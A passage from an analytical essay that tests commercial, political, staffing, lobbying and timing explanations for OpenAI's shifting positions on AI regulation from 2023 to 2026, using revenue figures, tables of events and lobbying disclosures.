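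| Main competitors | Google, Anthropic | Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek | Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX, DeepSeek, Moonshot |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that the latest valuation comes from a funding round OpenAI was still completing in November. Webull's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* gives the $600 billion as a target. It isn't strictly comparable with the 2025 figure, which included other companies' money.

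OpenAI has never covered its costs. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Altman that the company had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, and she worried that taxpayers might end up paying its bills. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion (Стаценко, 2026, *Выручка OpenAI в III квартале достигла $10 млрд*). Investors accept this because they expect rapid growth, and Fortune (2026) reported an internal forecast of more than $280 billion in revenue for 2030.

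OpenAI's lead had meanwhile shrunk. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was about $17 billion, although the two companies have calculated revenue differently. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) also described customers turning to cheaper Chinese models from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

A growing company loses more dollars while it waits for permission. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10 per cent, and an agency takes six months to license it:

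cost of the wait ≈ 10% × annualised revenue × ½ year

The wait would have cost OpenAI about $80 million at the end of 2023, $300 million in early 2025 and $2.5 billion in late 2026. Each figure is 5 per cent of revenue, so growth alone gave OpenAI no reason to change sides. Competition from DeepSeek was a better reason. Unlike OpenAI's American rivals, DeepSeek would not have waited for the agency, and customers who switched to a free Chinese model during the wait might never have come back.

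### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, Trump's first full day in office, he announced the Stargate project at the White House with Altman beside him. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX planned to invest $500 billion in American data centres for OpenAI over four years. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations. In May, the day before Altman's second Senate hearing, OpenAI announced a foreign extension of Stargate called OpenAI for Countries. "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it," Altman told the senators, as Goldman reported.

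OpenAI's own figures show why. Its computing capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and its revenue rose almost exactly in step:

$6 billion ÷ 0.6 gigawatts = $10 billion per gigawatt

$20 billion ÷ 1.9 gigawatts ≈ $10.5 billion per gigawatt

Some of this correlation must exist because a company with more customers rents more computers. But if OpenAI was short of capacity, a permit dispute that delayed one gigawatt by a year could have cost it roughly $10 billion in sales. The five duplicate state audits that Frazier and Thierer worried about would have cost $10 million, about a thousandth as much.

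Stargate therefore made the infrastructure requests in the March 2025 submission much more valuable, but raised the value of relief from state safety rules far less. If Lehane had ranked his requests by the money at stake, he would probably have put permits first, but he led with preemption. He may have feared a state ban on a release, or a large lawsuit, more than any compliance costs.

The project also gave OpenAI a reason to stay on good terms with the president, who could speed up federal permits and had lent his prestige to the announcement. By late 2026 it needed local goodwill as well. VandeHei and Allen reported that OpenAI wanted people to call its data centres "AI compute campuses", and that it would propose state laws giving residents a say in how companies build data centres. Because OpenAI needed sites in many states, it had good reason to work with state legislatures.

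### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's 2019 capped-profit structure limited what investors could earn, which made it harder to raise money as the sums grew. On 31 March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment but kept the right to withhold part of the money if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. In May, Altman told the Senate that becoming a public benefit corporation "would make it possible for us to raise the capital needed".

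On 28 October 2025, OpenAI finished converting its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The conversion removed the cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the board and received about 26 per cent of the shares. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

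The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, set conditions before they let the plan proceed. One condition was that the nonprofit's safety committee could halt the release of a model. OpenAI accepted this condition in the same year that it asked for a federal office with no power to veto releases.

Removing the profit cap gave investors more to gain from favourable laws. Profits above the cap had gone to the nonprofit, so a rule that reduced only those profits cost investors nothing. As ordinary shareholders, they now lose from any rule that reduces future profits. If the restructuring drove OpenAI's policy, we would expect the company to have pressed harder for protection from lawsuits after October 2025.

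OpenAI asked for liability protections in March 2025, while its profit cap still applied, but rejected "blanket safe harbors" in its blueprint of 2 June 2026. Six days later, it confidentially filed paperwork to sell shares to the public (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). A company preparing to list has to describe its legal risks to investors, and one federal law is easier to describe than fifty state laws, so the blueprint's preemption clause suited the listing, although its rejection of safe harbors did not.

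| Change in the business | Request it made more valuable | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate, January 2025 | Faster permits, power lines, tax credits and loans | Altman wanted more data centres in July 2024, but the detailed list followed Stargate |
| OpenAI for Countries, May 2025 | Freer export of chips to most countries | The request |
| Public benefit corporation, October 2025 | Protection from lawsuits | The request, which OpenAI dropped after restructuring |
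| Share listing, filed for in June 2026 | One national law | The request |

OpenAI knew its own plans, so it could have made a request to support a business change that had not happened yet. For example, SoftBank and OpenAI were negotiating when Lehane wrote to the White House. The reversal on liability is harder to explain this way.

### An explanation that fits too much

Critics can explain both OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 and its support for preemption in 2025 by self-interest. In 2023, when OpenAI was ahead, a licence requirement could have kept rivals out, which was the regulatory capture objection that senators and Marcus raised. In 2025, with rivals close behind, preemption could have saved it money and time. But if self-interest fits a request for strict rules as well as it fits a request for relief from them, it does not yet explain why OpenAI made either request.

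To be tested, the commercial explanation has to rule something out. It would have to predict that:

- OpenAI supports approval before release only while it has a clear lead;
- it prefers rules that burden its competitors more than itself;
- it does not accept a costly duty that it could easily have avoided;
- it does not give up revenue that no law requires it to give up.

OpenAI's change in position fits well with the loss of its lead. It had the strongest model in May 2023, when Altman proposed licensing. By the time he called prior approval disastrous two years later, several companies could match it. OpenAI's refusal to give CAISI a veto in 2026 is also consistent with its commercial interests, because a blocked model would by then have cost it billions of dollars.

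OpenAI's support for audits is compatible with almost any motive, because audits would neither cost it much nor protect it from its main competitors. At $2 million, an annual audit would cost OpenAI 0.004 per cent of its $50 billion in revenue, and Google and Anthropic could pay as easily. A company at the $500 million threshold in the House draft would pay 0.4 per cent, which is still not enough to drive it out of business. The most telling case is Illinois, where OpenAI could have asked for a law without audits and didn't. That counts against the commercial explanation, but only a little, because accepting audits was a cheap way to earn goodwill.

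The rejection of safe harbors is stronger evidence, because a single lawsuit over a catastrophe could cost more than a century of audits. The pause in training that OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 is also hard to explain commercially. Commercial pressure does not dictate one policy either, since Anthropic, with similar costs and its own share listing at stake, asked for the government to have the power to block releases.

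### The politicians OpenAI was addressing

OpenAI wrote its main proposals for very different audiences.

| Document | President | Congress | What the audience wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate testimony, May 2023 | Biden | Democratic Senate, Republican House | To avoid repeating its inaction on social media |
| White House submission, March 2025 | Trump | Republican majorities in both chambers | American dominance in AI |
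| Federal blueprint, June 2026 | Trump | Republican majorities, five months before the midterms | A compromise, after Congress had twice refused a moratorium |
| "Speed limits" plan, November 2026 | Trump | A lame-duck session, with Democrats expected to win the House | Tighter control of the industry |

OpenAI's March 2025 submission closely follows the new administration's language. In January, Trump ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House then invited ideas for keeping "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, and OpenAI complained in its reply about "overly burdensome state laws". In February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". OpenAI's submission a month later left out loss of control and misalignment.

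Lehane differed from the administration, however, in wanting to keep the AI Safety Institute in a new form and to adapt Biden's three export tiers. Some of the vocabulary also predated the administration. Altman had contrasted democratic AI with authoritarian AI in July 2024, and Kwon had complained about a patchwork of state laws that August. The new elements were the attack on bureaucracy, the legal relief for companies, and the silence about models that escape control.

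The mood in Washington helps explain that silence. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) found that the White House's desire to see frontier companies succeed had largely displaced talk of regulating them. A request for a licensing agency would have had almost no chance of success, and it might have reduced OpenAI's influence over permits and exports. OpenAI could therefore have dropped the proposal while still believing in it.

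OpenAI's leaders were also building personal ties with the administration. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, records that Altman attended a donors' dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago in March 2025. David Sacks also attended. Lehane's submission that month would have given Sacks a role in overseeing the new federal office. Brockman and his wife later gave $25 million to a committee supporting Trump, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. These contacts show that OpenAI wanted access, but they don't show what, if anything, anyone promised in return.

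An AI company out of favour with the federal government could lose business. In February 2026 the government banned Anthropic's tools in a dispute over ethical limits on their use, and Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply its own tools to the Pentagon.

In June 2026 OpenAI asked for compulsory federal evaluation in the same week that the administration chose a voluntary system, which suggests that it wasn't merely following whoever was in power. It was more likely responding to Congress than to the president. Republicans lacked the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, so preemption required Democratic support. After preemption failed in July and December 2025, OpenAI had strong reason to think that Democrats would not vote for it without federal duties. The duties in the blueprint also largely matched ones that California, New York and Illinois were already imposing, so apart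 from the federal evaluation, OpenAI was offering little that it wouldn't have had to do anyway.

### The people behind the documents

Three people wrote OpenAI's 2023 essay on superintelligence and thanked six others in it. By the time Lehane signed the White House submission, five of the nine had left the company or its board.

| Person | Position in May 2023 | Position in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
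| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Unchanged |
| Greg Brockman | President | Unchanged |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Left in May 2024 |
| Miles Brundage | Policy researcher | Left in October 2024 |
| Jade Leung | Governance researcher | Left for Britain's AI Safety Institute |
| Anna Makanju | Head of public policy | Still at OpenAI, but Lehane ran global affairs |
| John Schulman | Co-founder and researcher | Left in August 2024 |
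| Helen Toner | Board member | Left the board after it tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Co-founder and researcher | Still at OpenAI |

The departures of Leung and Brundage matter most here because both had also helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, the fullest case for licensing. OpenAI lost two of the people best able to turn licensing into a workable law. Lehane had been a lawyer in Bill Clinton's White House and had run policy for Airbnb while it fought city governments over short-term rentals, which gave him useful experience for a dispute about which level of government should make the rules. The rest of the company was changing too, and by May 2025 nearly a fifth of its staff worked in sales, Goldman reported.

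Still, new staff can explain only part of the change. Altman and Brockman had co-written the essay and had more authority than anyone who left. Altman himself called prior approval disastrous. Kwon, who signed the letter against SB 1047, was already OpenAI's general counsel in 2023.

Staff changes explain the 2026 shift even less well. Lehane signed the March 2025 request for preemption without federal duties and also called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, so his arrival cannot explain the change between the two positions.

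### Lobbying money and staff

OpenAI first lobbied the federal government in 2023. Official disclosures show rapid growth since then, but the company's revenue grew about as fast.

| Period | Federal lobbying | Annualised revenue at the end | Lobbying as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $1.6 billion | 0.016% |
| 2024 | $1.7 million | $6 billion | 0.028% |
| 2025 | Nearly $3 million | $20 billion | 0.015% |
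| First half of 2026 | $2.2 million | $40 billion | 0.011% at a yearly rate |

Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) gives the figures for the first two years, and Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* gives the figure for the third year. For 2026, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives $1 million for the first quarter, and Quartz (2026) gives $1.2 million for the second. Sacra's *OpenAI* gives the July revenue figure.

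The share of revenue that OpenAI spent on lobbying rose most in 2024. It spent $800,000 in the first half of that year, three times its total for 2023, according to *AI Lobby Expands*. OpenAI therefore began its lobbying campaign while Biden was president, before the election was decided.

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), its filing for the last quarter of 2025, lists $890,000 in spending and four in-house lobbyists, who contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Departments of Commerce and Labor. The topics listed are artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. The filing includes no specific bills or positions, so it doesn't show whether the lobbyists spent their time on preemption or on other issues such as infrastructure.

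Federal lobbying disclosures also omit OpenAI's work in Sacramento and Albany, and they don't have to include written replies to a public request for comments, such as the March 2025 submission. Election spending is separate and far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from a small group of AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterms, much of it through groups such as Leading the Future.

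OpenAI's hiring in 2026 suggests that it was preparing for a long period of state regulation, and for either party to win. In April it hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google, and Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) compared its methods to those of a political campaign. In September it added three specialists in state policy, according to Curi's *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). They included Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, and Caulder Harvill-Childs, who had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House. OpenAI would have had less use for state specialists if it had expected Congress to preempt state laws soon.

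### What the order of events rules out

A cause has to come before its effect, and several popular explanations of OpenAI's changes fail this simple test.

| Event | What OpenAI already supported | What it added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's election, November 2024 | Federal policy in place of state safety laws | Preemption in return for voluntary testing |
| DeepSeek's R1, 20 January 2025 | Preemption in return for voluntary testing | Warnings about a narrowing lead; three export tiers |
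| Congress's second refusal of a moratorium, December 2025 | Voluntary testing | State laws, audits and mandatory federal evaluation |
| Disclosure of the Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | Audits and mandatory federal evaluation | Notice to victims; safety cases before training |
| Midterm elections, 3 November 2026 | Mandatory rules and a plan for "speed limits" | Detailed proposals for limits on capability |

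OpenAI opposed state safety laws before Trump's victory, as Kwon's letter on SB 1047 shows. There is also some evidence that public and private positions differed before then. In an article that Espiritdescali reposted in 2024, congressional staffers said large technology companies supported regulation in public but pushed for light or voluntary rules in private. The staffers were describing the industry in general, so their account is only suggestive about OpenAI.

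The election better explains OpenAI's next request, which was for Congress to preempt state laws. Kwon's letter had not asked for this. OpenAI made the request in its Economic Blueprint of 13 January 2025, after Republicans had won the White House and both chambers of Congress.

That document came out a week before R1, so alarm over DeepSeek cannot have prompted the request for preemption, though R1 later gave OpenAI a new argument for it. DeepSeek had released an earlier model in December, but that model attracted much less attention in Washington.

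The Hugging Face incident came too late to explain OpenAI's return to supporting mandatory rules, since OpenAI disclosed it the month after publishing its federal blueprint. The break-in explains the narrower proposals that followed, especially the duty to notify victims. It may also have made OpenAI more willing to support a specific bill. Lehane's team began collecting its post-election proposals in August, the month after the disclosure.

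August was also three months before the midterms, so the timing doesn't show whether OpenAI was responding to politics or to advances in AI. VandeHei and Allen expected AI companies to face a harsher Washington after the vote, and called OpenAI's plans an attempt to "get in sync" with it. They described some of the proposals as repackaged. Lehane told them the company was responding to "rapidly advancing capabilities". Both pressures were growing that autumn. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23 per cent more on federal lobbying in the third quarter than in the second, as both parties criticised the industry.

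The next Congress will be a better test of whether OpenAI's proposals depend mainly on who holds power or on what its models can do. In the first case, the proposals should become stricter when OpenAI's critics control committees and softer if those critics lose control. In the second, OpenAI should keep asking for binding limits even when nobody in Washington is threatening to impose them.
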